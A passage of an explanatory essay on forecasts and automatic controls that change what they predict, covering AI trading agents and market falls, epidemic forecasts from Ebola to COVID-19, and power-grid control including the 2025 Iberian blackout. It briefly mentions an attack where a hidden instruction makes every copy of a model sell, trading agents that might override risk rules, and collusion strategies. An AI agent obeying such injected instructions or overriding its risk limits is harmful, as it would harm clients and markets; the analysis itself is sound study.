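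The number of AI companies behind the agents made no difference to these falls, even though one provider served 80% of the simulated clients and the agents' views were only as diverse as those of about two independent investors. An agent that prefers one share to another sells the second to buy the first. If millions of agents agree, those two prices move a lot, but the market as a whole barely moves. The whole market falls only when agents sell shares for cash, which in this model they do mostly because of the risk rules.

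| Remedy | Change in severe agent-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No clear change |
| Adding random variation to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk settings | 52% smaller |
| Capping agents' trading on days of heavy trading | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Slower trades, varied settings and a moderate cap together | 63% smaller |

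The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. The best single change depended on the rule. Varying the settings worked well for volatility limits, and slower trading worked better for rules that respond to losses.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, argue that adding trading agents built on the same model does not spread risk, and that using different models is one of the few things that would help. Their argument concerns attacks, such as a hidden instruction that makes every copy of a model sell, and Kohli's results support it for such attacks. When false information reached only the largest provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. Diversity did not help when the same false information reached every provider.

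Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper than the actual 39.7%, and the combined remedy cut the extra fall to 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

The remedies worked under 14 alternative assumptions, but none of these included traders who anticipate the agents. As Kohli acknowledges, such traders could either steady the market or sell ahead of the agents. Selling ahead is a particular problem for slower trades, because an agent that spreads its sales over five days gives others four days to sell first, as some traders did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Slowing trades may also make the market less stable. This happened in a simulation by Meng and Chen when delays applied to only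 some traders, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them.

Kohli's results also depend on other investors' willingness to buy. In an extra test where buyers retreated more sharply under market stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely without the remedies, while all three stayed stable with them. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely a collapse is, but they suggest that the average results may understate how bad the worst outcomes can be.

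### How far this applies to real markets

The collusion experiments make collusion easier by using two speculators with the same learning method in a market whose rules never change. In Dou and colleagues' accompanying theory, adding speculators weakens collusion. At one round per second, 20 million rounds of learning would also take more than three years of US trading days, and rivals would change their strategies long before then. A firm could train its program much faster in a simulator, but only against simulated rivals.

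Current AI agents could behave worse than these simple programs. The planning programs behaved worse than the simpler ones, and current agents can plan far better than either. They can also read about price-trigger strategies instead of discovering them by accident.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the correlations between their views on measurements of real models. A real agent might override a risk rule if it recognised that everyone else was selling, or it might sell sooner for the same reason. Kohli's finding about risk rules is probably the most transferable result here, because it does not depend on how the agents reach their decisions.

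Nobody knows exactly how much trading AI agents do in late 2026. Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which firms use which algorithms, and Kohli writes that data on trading by household agents "do not yet exist at scale". Surveys show that many investors use AI, but they mostly don't measure trading by AI agents. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. An investor who asks a chatbot about a share and then places the order has not given the chatbot any control authority.

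Meng and Chen cite an industry report in which about 91% of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to. Those tools could include ones that only summarise documents. Meng and Chen also put algorithms' share of stock trading at 60% to 80%, but the studies they cite for this date from 2011 and 2014, so the algorithms are mostly the older, rule-based kind. Some learning systems are clearly in use. For example, US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning.

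The largest digital advice platform for household savings that Kohli mentions advises on $344.6 billion. Even if all of that were in US shares and an AI agent controlled every dollar, it would be well under 1% of the value of US shares. Kohli's main results assume that agents have 5% of the market. But the effect in the model is not proportional to the agents' share, and agents with 1% of the market cause severe falls 44% as large as those they cause with 5%.

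## Epidemic forecasts that changed the epidemic

Prices can respond to a forecast within seconds. Epidemics respond over weeks, as people decide whom to meet and governments decide what to close. Most epidemic forecasts build on the *SIR model*, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. If S and I are the shares of people who are susceptible and infected, then each day

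new infections = β × S × I, and recoveries = γ × I.

Here β measures how often people have contacts that could pass on the disease, and 1/γ is the number of days someone stays infectious. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. As more people become immune, this average falls to R₀ × S, and infections decline once it drops below 1. With an R₀ of 3, that happens when a third of people are still susceptible, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak.

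### When people react to the numbers

The basic model keeps β fixed and produces a single wave. In a real epidemic, people see fewer others when reported deaths rise, and they relax when deaths fall. Suppose that new infections would double every week if nobody reacted, but people cut their contacts so that

next week's infections = this week's × 2 ÷ (1 + reported infections ÷ 1,000).

This formula leaves out immunity to isolate the effect of behaviour. If reports are immediate, infections rise smoothly from 100 a week and level off at 1,000. If reports are three weeks old, which is roughly the delay when people judge the danger by deaths, infections climb to about 3,700 in week 7, fall to about 130 by week 13 and reach about 3,300 in week 22. These waves continue indefinitely, whereas with a two-week delay they gradually die out.

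A forecast can remove these waves if it correctly estimates today's infections from old reports, because people then react as if there were no delay. A forecaster who assumed that infections had kept doubling every week would multiply the three-week-old figure by eight. If people believed this forecast, the waves would continue at an eighth of their former height. The forecast would be badly wrong much of the time, but it would prevent most of the infections.

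### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a forecast for Liberia and Sierra Leone, where cases were doubling about every 20 days. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if neither the response nor people's behaviour changed. Correcting for unreported cases raised this to 1.4 million. They also projected that the epidemic would almost be over by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that reduced transmission, and the dead were buried safely. They wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as planned measures took effect.

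*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 28,610 reported cases for the whole epidemic, including Guinea and the months after January. The projection for two of the three countries was about 19 times that total.

For Liberia, a later CDC analysis helps to divide the gap between the response and model error. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, compare three figures for 31 October 2014:

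| Liberia, total cases by 31 October 2014 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Original forecast with no further change | About 23,000 |
| Refitted model with no isolation or safe burials from 23 September | About 15,300 |
| Reported | 6,525 |

In the refitted model, isolation and safer care prevented about 9,100 cases, equal to 55% of the gap between forecast and outcome. This probably overstates the effect of the expanded response, because the original forecast already assumed that about 18% of patients were in treatment units or safer settings, while the refitted comparison assumes no such care. The rest of the gap combines model error with changes that people made on their own, and these figures are not enough to separate the two.

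There is good evidence of model error. Chowell and colleagues found that local outbreaks mostly grew more slowly than exponentially, even in one Guinean district before any large intervention. Ebola spread mainly within households and extended families, so an infected person soon ran out of new people to infect. Slower growth makes a large difference over four months. If 8,000 cases at the end of September double every 20 days, they reach about 390,000 by 20 January, but if they double every 30 days, they reach about 106,000. Chretien's *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures were too high. Forecasting methods that made growth slow over time had errors about 90% smaller.

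Behaviour mattered too. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* modelled the outbreak in one Liberian county. When the model ignored changes in behaviour, it gave an even chance of at least 13,411 cases there by 1 November, about twice the total for all of Liberia. When the researchers let awareness rise gradually, the model fitted the data well.

The forecast itself is harder to credit. CDC staff say in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the forecast contributed to the decision to increase aid rapidly, and ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. But Liberia's confirmed cases peaked in the first week of September, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, before CDC published the forecast. The 11 treatment units the US military built there treated only 28 Ebola patients (Stars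 and Stripes, *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*). Sierra Leone's cases peaked in late November, so the forecast had more time to make a difference there.

### Report 9 and a switch for restrictions

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the disease. The team thought such inaction unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even without government orders. They projected about 250,000 British deaths under milder measures and concluded that only suppression, pushing the reproduction number below 1, would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

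Suppression might have to last until a vaccine arrived, so Ferguson and colleagues simulated a closed-loop policy that allowed breaks from some restrictions. In one version, social distancing and school closures start when intensive-care units diagnose more than 100 COVID-19 cases in a week, and stop when the weekly number falls below 50. Isolation of the sick and quarantine of their households continue throughout. The distancing and closures are in force for about two thirds of the simulated period.

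Restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital cases. If cases were doubling every five days, 100 a week could become 700 to 1,800 before a new restriction had any visible effect. Isolation and quarantine would slow this growth, but the threshold for restrictions still has to be far below what hospitals can handle. With an R₀ of 2.4 and all the measures in use, raising the threshold from 100 cases a week to 400 tripled projected deaths over two years, from 13,000 to 39,000.

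The UK recorded well over 150,000 COVID-19 deaths in the two years after the report, several hundred thousand fewer than the headline projection. This gap does not in itself show an error, because the projection assumed no response to the epidemic and there was one. Nobody can say exactly how much of the gap was due to the law, voluntary caution or model error, because there is no comparable Britain where contacts, treatment and immunity all stayed the same.

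The suppression scenarios are a closer comparison, since Britain did alternate between restrictions and reopening. They projected between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years, depending on R₀, the measures and the threshold. More people died than any of these scenarios projected, so the forecasts were, if anything, too optimistic. This comparison is also imperfect, because ministers decided case by case when to impose restrictions, more transmissible variants appeared, and vaccines arrived before the two years were over.

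### The University of Illinois in autumn 2020

The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign reopened in August 2020 with the help of a simulation of some 46,000 people. The university planned to test students twice a week and isolate anyone infected. *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) reports the modellers' predictions. Without any measures, each case would lead to about three more. Masks, distancing and testing twice a week would reduce that to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and a phone app would reduce it to 0.19. These figures assumed that every student complied, but with 60% compliance each case would still lead to only 0.5 more.

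The modellers forecast 686 cases by Thanksgiving under the strongest measures, according to the local news site CU-CitizenAccess. Less than two weeks into the term, the university's case count had passed the forecast for the whole semester. The final count was more than 3,800, according to Illinois Newsroom's *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic*.

The university blamed the spike on large parties and on students who ignored instructions to quarantine after testing positive, according to WBEZ's *COVID-19 spike at the University of Illinois prompts student crackdown* (2020). The model had accounted for some parties, but not for infected students avoiding isolation. The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University’s COVID-19 predictions* (2020) reports that Brent Roberts, who directed the university's centre for behavioural science, had doubted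 before term began that models could predict what students would do.

The starting number was also wrong. The forecast included about 200 cases among returning students, but the initial bump was more than 1,700, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *University of Illinois COVID-19 cases surge past official predictions* (2020). When the reproduction number is a constant R below 1, a starting group of N cases leads to

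N ÷ (1 − R)

cases in total. With R at 0.5, 200 cases become 400, while 1,700 become 3,400. A larger start could therefore explain much of the excess even if the measures worked about as well as the model predicted for 60% compliance. But some of the 1,700 had probably caught the virus at parties after they arrived, so the two causes overlap.

The forecast missed by about 3,100 cases, nearly all because the model's assumptions were wrong. KFF Health News' *Students’ Mass Migration Back to College Gets a Failing Grade* reports that the university asked students on 2 September to stay in for two weeks, and that cases then fell. Without that request, the forecast would probably have missed by more. There is no good evidence that students took more risks because the forecast was reassuring; they were responding to the rules and to each other.

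The programme worked even though the forecast was wrong. Ranoa and colleagues report no COVID-19 hospitalisations or deaths in the university community that autumn. Frequent testing let the university see the error within days and act on the new numbers.

### Why the best-timed intervention is fragile

*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) examines how to minimize an epidemic's peak with restrictions that can last only a limited time, such as 28 days. Morris, Rossine and colleagues proved that the best plan first holds infections steady and then stops transmission completely. With an R₀ of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days, this plan cuts the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. A fixed level of restriction does almost as well if it starts at the right time.

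The importance of timing is easiest to see in a simpler plan that stops all transmission for 28 days. During that time, the infected share falls to about 14% of its starting value, and the SIR equations then give

later peak ≈ 30% − 0.86 × share infected at the start.

Starting the intervention later lowers the second peak, because more people are already immune or about to be, but raises the first. The best time to start is when 16% of people are infected, which makes the two peaks equal.

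| Start of the 28 days | Infected at the start | Later peak | Highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week early | 8% | 23% | 23% |
| Best time | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| One week late | 26% | 8% | 26% |
| Never | – | – | 30% |

Starting a week late loses about two thirds of the benefit, and starting a week early loses about half. The epidemic's highest point is the larger of two peaks, and changing the start date raises one while lowering the other. A graph of the highest point against the start date is therefore V-shaped, whereas in many optimisation problems the curve is flat near the best choice and small errors matter little. Each day's error in either direction raises the highest point by more than a percentage point. The best plan also requires people to wait while infections are growing fast, so a short delay makes a large difference. An error of a week is easy to make when hospital figures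 are two to three weeks behind.

Starting too early is also safer than starting too late, when the worst moment has already happened. After an early start, the larger peak is still weeks away, so officials can correct the mistake, and by the time the peak arrives hospitals may have more beds and doctors may have better treatments.

Morris and colleagues recommend acting early and adding weak, long-lasting measures. In their model, cutting transmission by 25% throughout the epidemic lowers the peak to about 20% without any short intervention. That is a lower peak than the 28-day shutdown achieves if it starts a week early or late. The weak measures also slow the growth of infections, so mistiming the shutdown does less damage. However, people have to accept them for much longer, and compliance may fade.

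### Trust in the forecaster

People's response to a forecast depends on whether they believe it, and that depends partly on how earlier forecasts turned out. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argued in 2021 that pandemic models affect the pandemics they model, and described how Report 9 may have influenced scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. The public can then lose trust in modellers whose forecast would have come true if nobody had responded to it. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) builds on this point with simulated people who decide whether to trust a forecaster by comparing its past accuracy with that of their own expectations.

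Suppose someone trusts a forecaster and their own judgement equally. The forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 90%, and the person puts it at 50%. If the warning leads people to avert the disaster, the updating rule that Góis and colleagues use lowers the person's trust in the forecaster from 50% to 17%. A second averted disaster lowers it to 4%, and the person may ignore the third warning. The mistake is to treat the warning as a forecast of what will happen, when it is a forecast of what would happen if nobody responded.

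Modellers can partly avoid this by also publishing short-range forecasts, which leave less time for a response. The CDC's Ebola model came within 9% of reported cases in both countries over 11 to 16 days, but that was little guide to its accuracy over four months. Publishing several conditional forecasts is more honest than publishing one number, though people may ignore them if they are too complicated.

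More accurate forecasts do not always leave people better off. In a game that Góis and colleagues study, a group avoids a likely loss only if enough members give something up to prevent it, as when a community needs enough people to take precautions. Suppose three people have $100 each, and everyone has a 50% chance of losing everything unless at least two of them spend $30 each on precautions. Each person sees a forecast of what the others will do, and takes precautions only if it shows exactly one other person doing so.

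If the forecast is that nobody will act, nobody does, because no one can change the outcome alone. The forecast is perfectly accurate, and the group can expect to keep $150. If the forecast is that Ann and Ben will act and Carl won't, Ann and Ben each see that they are needed and Carl sees that he isn't, so all three do as forecast. This forecast is also perfectly accurate, and the group keeps $240. As with the bank run, rewarding accuracy alone does not favour the better outcome.

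Góis and colleagues proved that in a cooperation game, if everyone in a large, fully connected group trusts the forecaster, repeated retraining almost always ends with nobody cooperating. People end up cooperating only if the first forecast has almost exactly the right number of cooperators, which a random forecast rarely does. In simulations with 20 people, a neural network trained to raise welfare achieved more cooperation, but its forecasts were less accurate. It also had access to the rule people used to decide, which no health agency has. The game is much simpler than an epidemic, and an agency that published false forecasts for people's own good would risk losing their trust once they found out.

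### Policies designed by AI

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to design epidemic policies in simulators. A program chooses restrictions each week and is rewarded for limiting both infections and economic damage. If the simulator supplies exact infection counts and restrictions take effect immediately, the program will probably learn something close to the fragile plan that Morris and colleagues derived. Training it with late or inaccurate counts and people who sometimes disobey should favour earlier and steadier measures. Some researchers also use language models to simulate people deciding whether to stay home after reading about the outbreak. This makes the simulated responses more varied, but not necessarily more realistic.

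There is no well-known case of a government letting a learning program decide when to close schools or order people to stay home. In the summer of 2020, however, Greece used a reinforcement learning system called Eva for a narrower task, choosing which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva learned from the results of earlier tests and reserved some tests for groups of travellers about whom it had little data, much as a dual controller would. Its developers estimated that it found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have.

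Eva's task was much easier than deciding when to impose lockdowns. Test results came back within days, a bad choice wasted a test rather than needlessly closing a city, and travellers had little chance to change their behaviour in response. Even so, the figure of 1.85 depends on a model of what random testing would have found, because Greece did not run the two methods side by side.

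## Power grids and the side effects of automatic control

A government usually has days to decide on a lockdown, but a power grid can collapse in seconds. Grid engineers therefore leave the fastest decisions to automatic devices. Each device usually reacts only to local conditions, and many acting together can cause problems that none would cause alone.

### How a grid stays in balance

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current per second. When customers use more power than the generators produce, the difference is drawn from the energy of the generators' spinning parts, which slow down, and the frequency falls. Too much production speeds them up and raises the frequency. The frequency is nearly the same across the whole connected network, so a device in Lisbon can detect a power shortage in Poland.

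Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the network and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long transmission line absorbs reactive power when it is heavily loaded and supplies it when it is lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

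| Timescale | Frequency | Voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Spinning machines release or store energy, and automatic reserves change their output | Some generators and electronic devices adjust their reactive power automatically |
| Minutes | Slower reserves replace the fast ones | Operators switch lines, transformer settings and shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) |
| Hours | Markets and operators schedule power stations | Operators check that enough voltage-controlling power stations will be running |

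The fast reserve in continental Europe is about 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of three large power stations, and all of it is in use once the frequency is 0.2 Hz above or below 50 Hz. Losing 1.5 GW of production would therefore lower the frequency to about 49.9 Hz until slower reserves took over. At 49 Hz, automatic switches start to cut off customers.

Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine matter most over hours, the timescale on which operators decide which power stations to run. Faster controls then correct the forecast errors. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), the growth of wind and solar power has increased the need for these corrections. Unlike the wind, customers and their machines may respond to a forecast.

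### Customers who chase the peak

Texas charges large electricity users for the transmission network based on how much they use during the busiest 15 minutes of each month from June to September. These periods are called the "four coincident peaks", or 4CP. A factory that switches off during all four can avoid most of the charge, but nobody knows which 15 minutes will count until the month is over. Forecasting the peaks has become a business, and the electricity retailer Vistra emails customers the day before a likely peak and again on the day, according to its *Using Less to Save More With 4 Coincident Peak*. Grid Status' *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT’s 4CP Program* reports that one badly managed hour can wipe out a year's savings.

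Suppose demand would reach 80 GW at 4:45 p.m. and 79.5 GW at 5:15 p.m., and customers who follow the forecast can cut 1 GW. If the forecast puts the peak at 4:45 and they cut their use only then, demand at 4:45 falls to 79 GW and the peak moves to 5:15, when they are back at full power. If the forecast puts the peak at 5:15, they cut their use then and the peak stays at 4:45. Neither forecast can come true if all these customers act on it, much like the forecast for the student near the cutoff.

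Customers can avoid this by cutting their use at both times, which leaves the peak at 4:45. The largest industrial users studied in *The response of large industrial energy consumers to four coincident peak (4CP)* (Zarnikau and Thal, 2013) did roughly this. They cut consumption by up to 4%, usually for two to three hours, because they could not tell which interval would count. Their uncertainty helped keep the peak from moving. A more precise forecast would tempt them to make shorter cuts, which are more likely to shift the peak.

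Batteries complicate the forecast further. ERCOT's *4-CP Peak Determination* (2024), a notice from the Texas grid operator, warns that its real-time demand figure includes power that storage facilities draw from the grid, which the peak calculation excludes. The displayed figure may therefore reach its highest point at a different time from the calculated peak.

The charge has also become a poor signal of when power is scarce. Power is scarcest when *net load* (demand minus wind and solar production) is highest, which in summer is often around sunset. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) reports that 4CP drives most of the reductions customers make in Texas, but does not match the highest peaks in net load. A customer with a perfect 4CP forecast may switch off at 5 p.m., when solar power is still plentiful, and return to full power by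 sunset. A 2025 state law requires the Texas regulator to evaluate the method, according to a filing by the power company NRG (2025).

### Prices that swing back and forth

Charging customers the current wholesale price seems a more direct way to get them to use less when power is scarce. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, showed that this creates a closed loop, which can be unstable:

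1. The operator forecasts demand for the next five minutes, often by assuming that it will equal the last five.
2. The operator sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet that forecast.
3. Customers see the price and adjust their use.
4. Their new demand becomes the next forecast.

The *price elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same measure for producers. Ignoring signs, Roozbehani and colleagues proved that prices settle if, at every price,

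elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply < 1.

Suppose a 1% rise in price increases supply by 1% and leads customers on real-time prices to cut their use by 2%. If 40% of demand is on real-time prices, total demand falls by 0.8%, and the ratio of demand response to supply response is 0.8. A price that starts 10% too high reduces demand by about 8%, so the next price is about 8% too low, the one after that is 6.4% too high, and the swings eventually die out. If 60% of demand is on real-time prices, the ratio is 1.2 and the errors grow from 10% to 12%, then 14.4%. Near the balance point, the swings die out only if less than half of demand is on real-time prices. A pilot with 5% of customers would not reveal the problem.

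Real households respond much less than this, but producers also respond much less when nearly every power station is already running. If a 1% higher price cuts demand by 0.1% and raises supply by 0.05%, the ratio is 2. The loop is therefore most likely to become unstable when power is scarce.

Volatility can increase well before that point. Roozbehani and colleagues derived an upper limit on volatility that is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so the limit doubles when the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9. They also simulated a day with new prices every five minutes. With about 30% of demand on real-time prices, volatility was 2.3 times as high as when customers did not see those prices. In another market, where over 90% of demand was on real-time prices and supply responded less to price, volatility was 51 times as high.

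Basing the forecast on several past periods was less effective here than it was for the navigation app. In simulations it could calm small swings at ratios up to about 3, but from an arbitrary starting point it failed at ratios above 1.05. Limits on how fast customers can change their use would help more. The model leaves out congested lines and limits on power stations' output, and it assumes customers do not plan ahead, so the threshold for a real grid could be quite different.

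### Hundreds of thousands of identical switches

Until 2011, solar installations in Germany had to switch off if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule made sense for a few small installations, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power. But by then so many had the same setting that, according to BMWi, about 9 GW could have disconnected at once on a sunny day, three times what the European reserve could replace.

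At 50.2 Hz, the grid has a surplus of about 3 GW, and the fast reserve is already holding production down by that amount. Losing 9 GW of solar power turns the surplus into a shortage of 6 GW. The reserve can then raise production by 3 GW, only half the shortage, so the frequency falls. If it reached 49.5 Hz, it would trigger another shared disconnection setting. BMWi cites a study that found wind farms, small power plants and other installations with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect at that frequency.

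The fix was to make the installations respond gradually or at different frequencies. If 9 GW of panels had switch-off points spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz would remove only 0.9 GW, and the frequency would stop rising once the surplus was gone. Kohli's simulated savings agents benefited from varied risk settings for a similar reason.

The repair was slow because the devices belonged to so many people. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German forum on grid technology, counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings, after exempting small rooftop systems. A 2012 ordinance made the change compulsory. pv magazine (2014) reported that Germany had retrofitted 200,000 installations by August 2014, after delays in coordinating network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. Since 2018, all new solar inverters in Europe have had to reduce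 their output in stages, and Clean Energy Wire reports cases in which this has steadied the frequency.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the final report, calls this the first blackout of its kind because the grid failed from too much voltage.

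AI was not among the many causes that the panel identified. An ENTSO-E official said nothing pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (2025).

Forecasts did play a part in the blackout. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, uses forecasts of demand and cross-border trade to decide how many conventional power stations it needs for voltage control each day. The evening before the blackout, a station in Andalusia became unavailable. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that another station replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, reports that the number of such stations scheduled that day was the lowest of the year.

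Wind and solar plants were producing much of Spain's power, but the rules did not let them make up for the missing voltage control. They had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at 100 units of output would absorb only 10 at 50 units of output, which would raise the voltage even if it was already too high.

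### Whether the response to the oscillations raised the voltage

Just after noon on 28 April 2025, power on the Spanish grid began to swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second, and it continued for almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces these swings to one solar plant in the province of Badajoz, which probably had a fault in its controls. At 12:19 a slower swing began, in which the Iberian grid moved against the rest of Europe. Operators are familiar with this kind of swing and have a standard procedure for damping it.

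Spain's operators reconnected transmission lines, cut exports to France and Portugal, and set a direct-current link with France to export a constant 1,000 megawatts (MW). The swings died down. ENTSO-E and Red Eléctrica agree that these measures also raised the voltage. With lower exports, the lines carried less power and so supplied more reactive power. The export cuts also reduced production, mainly at solar plants in the south, which then absorbed less reactive power. The swings had earlier pushed the voltage down, so the operators had disconnected shunt reactors, which they now needed to reconnect to lower the voltage.

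The measures therefore contributed to the blackout but don't explain it by themselves. By 12:32 the swings had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), the usual European ceiling for a 400 kV grid. But the operators had few ways left to stop another rise. Only about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had to switch in the rest by hand. They had also asked for a gas-fired power station in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

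Red Eléctrica argues that the measures were necessary and that conventional power stations should have absorbed more reactive power. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and argues that the operators treated the symptoms of the oscillations without removing their cause. Both have an interest in the answer, since Red Eléctrica ran the grid and two companies that own power stations, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. The panel partly supports each side, finding that the power stations' voltage control was ineffective and that the manually operated reactors were too slow.

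### How the disconnections spread

At 12:32 the voltage began to rise again. Large wind and solar plants had reduced their output by about 500 MW, and so absorbed less reactive power. Then equipment began disconnecting to prevent damage. The table combines figures from Gouverneur and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | What happened | Production lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar plants, including rooftop panels, reduced output or disconnected | About 525 MW |
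| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped exporting | |

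Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others and made them more likely to disconnect. Forced selling spreads among leveraged funds in much the same way. The grid cascade came from devices following fixed rules that reinforced each other, not from chaos or a response to a published forecast.

The safety margin was also very thin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, and some generators could disconnect above that voltage. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Near Granada, the grid side of the transformer was at only 417.9 kV when its protection acted.

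The last defence was an automatic scheme that cuts off customers when the frequency falls, which worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when power is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which EPRI notes can raise an excessive voltage further. Meanwhile, the direct-current link was still exporting at the constant rate operators had set to damp the oscillations, although Spain was by then short of power.

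The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding spinning machinery, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### Programs that advise and programs that act

In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants trained programs to run a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A program could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations or change generators' output, and its run ended if the grid blacked out. Rearranging connections costs almost nothing, but there are far too many combinations for a person to check. From 2020, some rounds added an opponent that disconnected lines. Successful programs often did nothing while every line was within its limits,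 and otherwise simulated a shortlist of actions before choosing one. A later round also tested whether programs could warn a human operator before failing.

The competitions showed that learning programs can relieve overloaded lines in ways that operators might not find. They provide little evidence about how such programs would handle a collapse like the one in Spain, because the simulator calculated a steady state at five-minute intervals, and the whole Iberian cascade would have fitted between two steps.

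In control rooms, AI mostly forecasts and advises, as Wilden and Larson also found. The Dutch operator TenneT developed a tool that suggests how to rearrange substations to relieve expected congestion, and its staff decide whether to use the suggestions. A grid company in Jiangsu, China, connected a reinforcement learning prototype to its control centre to propose voltage adjustments every five minutes. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to help staff work through reports of equipment outages. There is no well-known case of a transmission operator letting a learning program switch lines on a national grid without a person's approval.

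Software has more freedom at the edges of the grid. Many large batteries in Australia use programs that change their market offers automatically, and companies elsewhere control thousands of home batteries and car chargers at once. Each battery or charger is small, but many acting together could disturb the grid, as Germany's small solar installations could. A fleet that charges whenever the price drops also increases the share of demand that responds to real-time prices, which can make those prices unstable.

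Whether advice is enough depends on how much time operators have to act on it. In Spain, about ten minutes passed between the end of the oscillations and the final rise in voltage. A program that predicted how each damping measure would affect the voltage could have been useful then, and more useful before the operators chose the measures. It would have had to be fast, because EPRI says that operators' analysis tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so a quick series of switching actions can make their results out of date. Once the transformer near Granada disconnected, there were 22 seconds until Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. Nobody could have read and approved a recommendation in that time, so only automatic devices could have helped.

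Those devices don't have to use AI. The panel recommends that reactors switch automatically and that wind and solar plants respond to voltage. According to EPRI, about half of the comparable equipment in France already switches automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. But they need careful coordination, because many reactors with identical settings could repeat the German mistake.

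### Why grids are a favourable case

A power grid is in several ways better suited to automatic control than a market or an epidemic. Its physics is known and does not change when someone publishes a forecast. Investigators could rerun the Iberian blackout in a simulator with more spinning machinery or more reactive power, but nobody can rerun the October 1987 crash with fewer portfolio insurers and be confident of the result. Developers can use the same kind of simulator to test an AI controller against thousands of faults before connecting it to a real grid.

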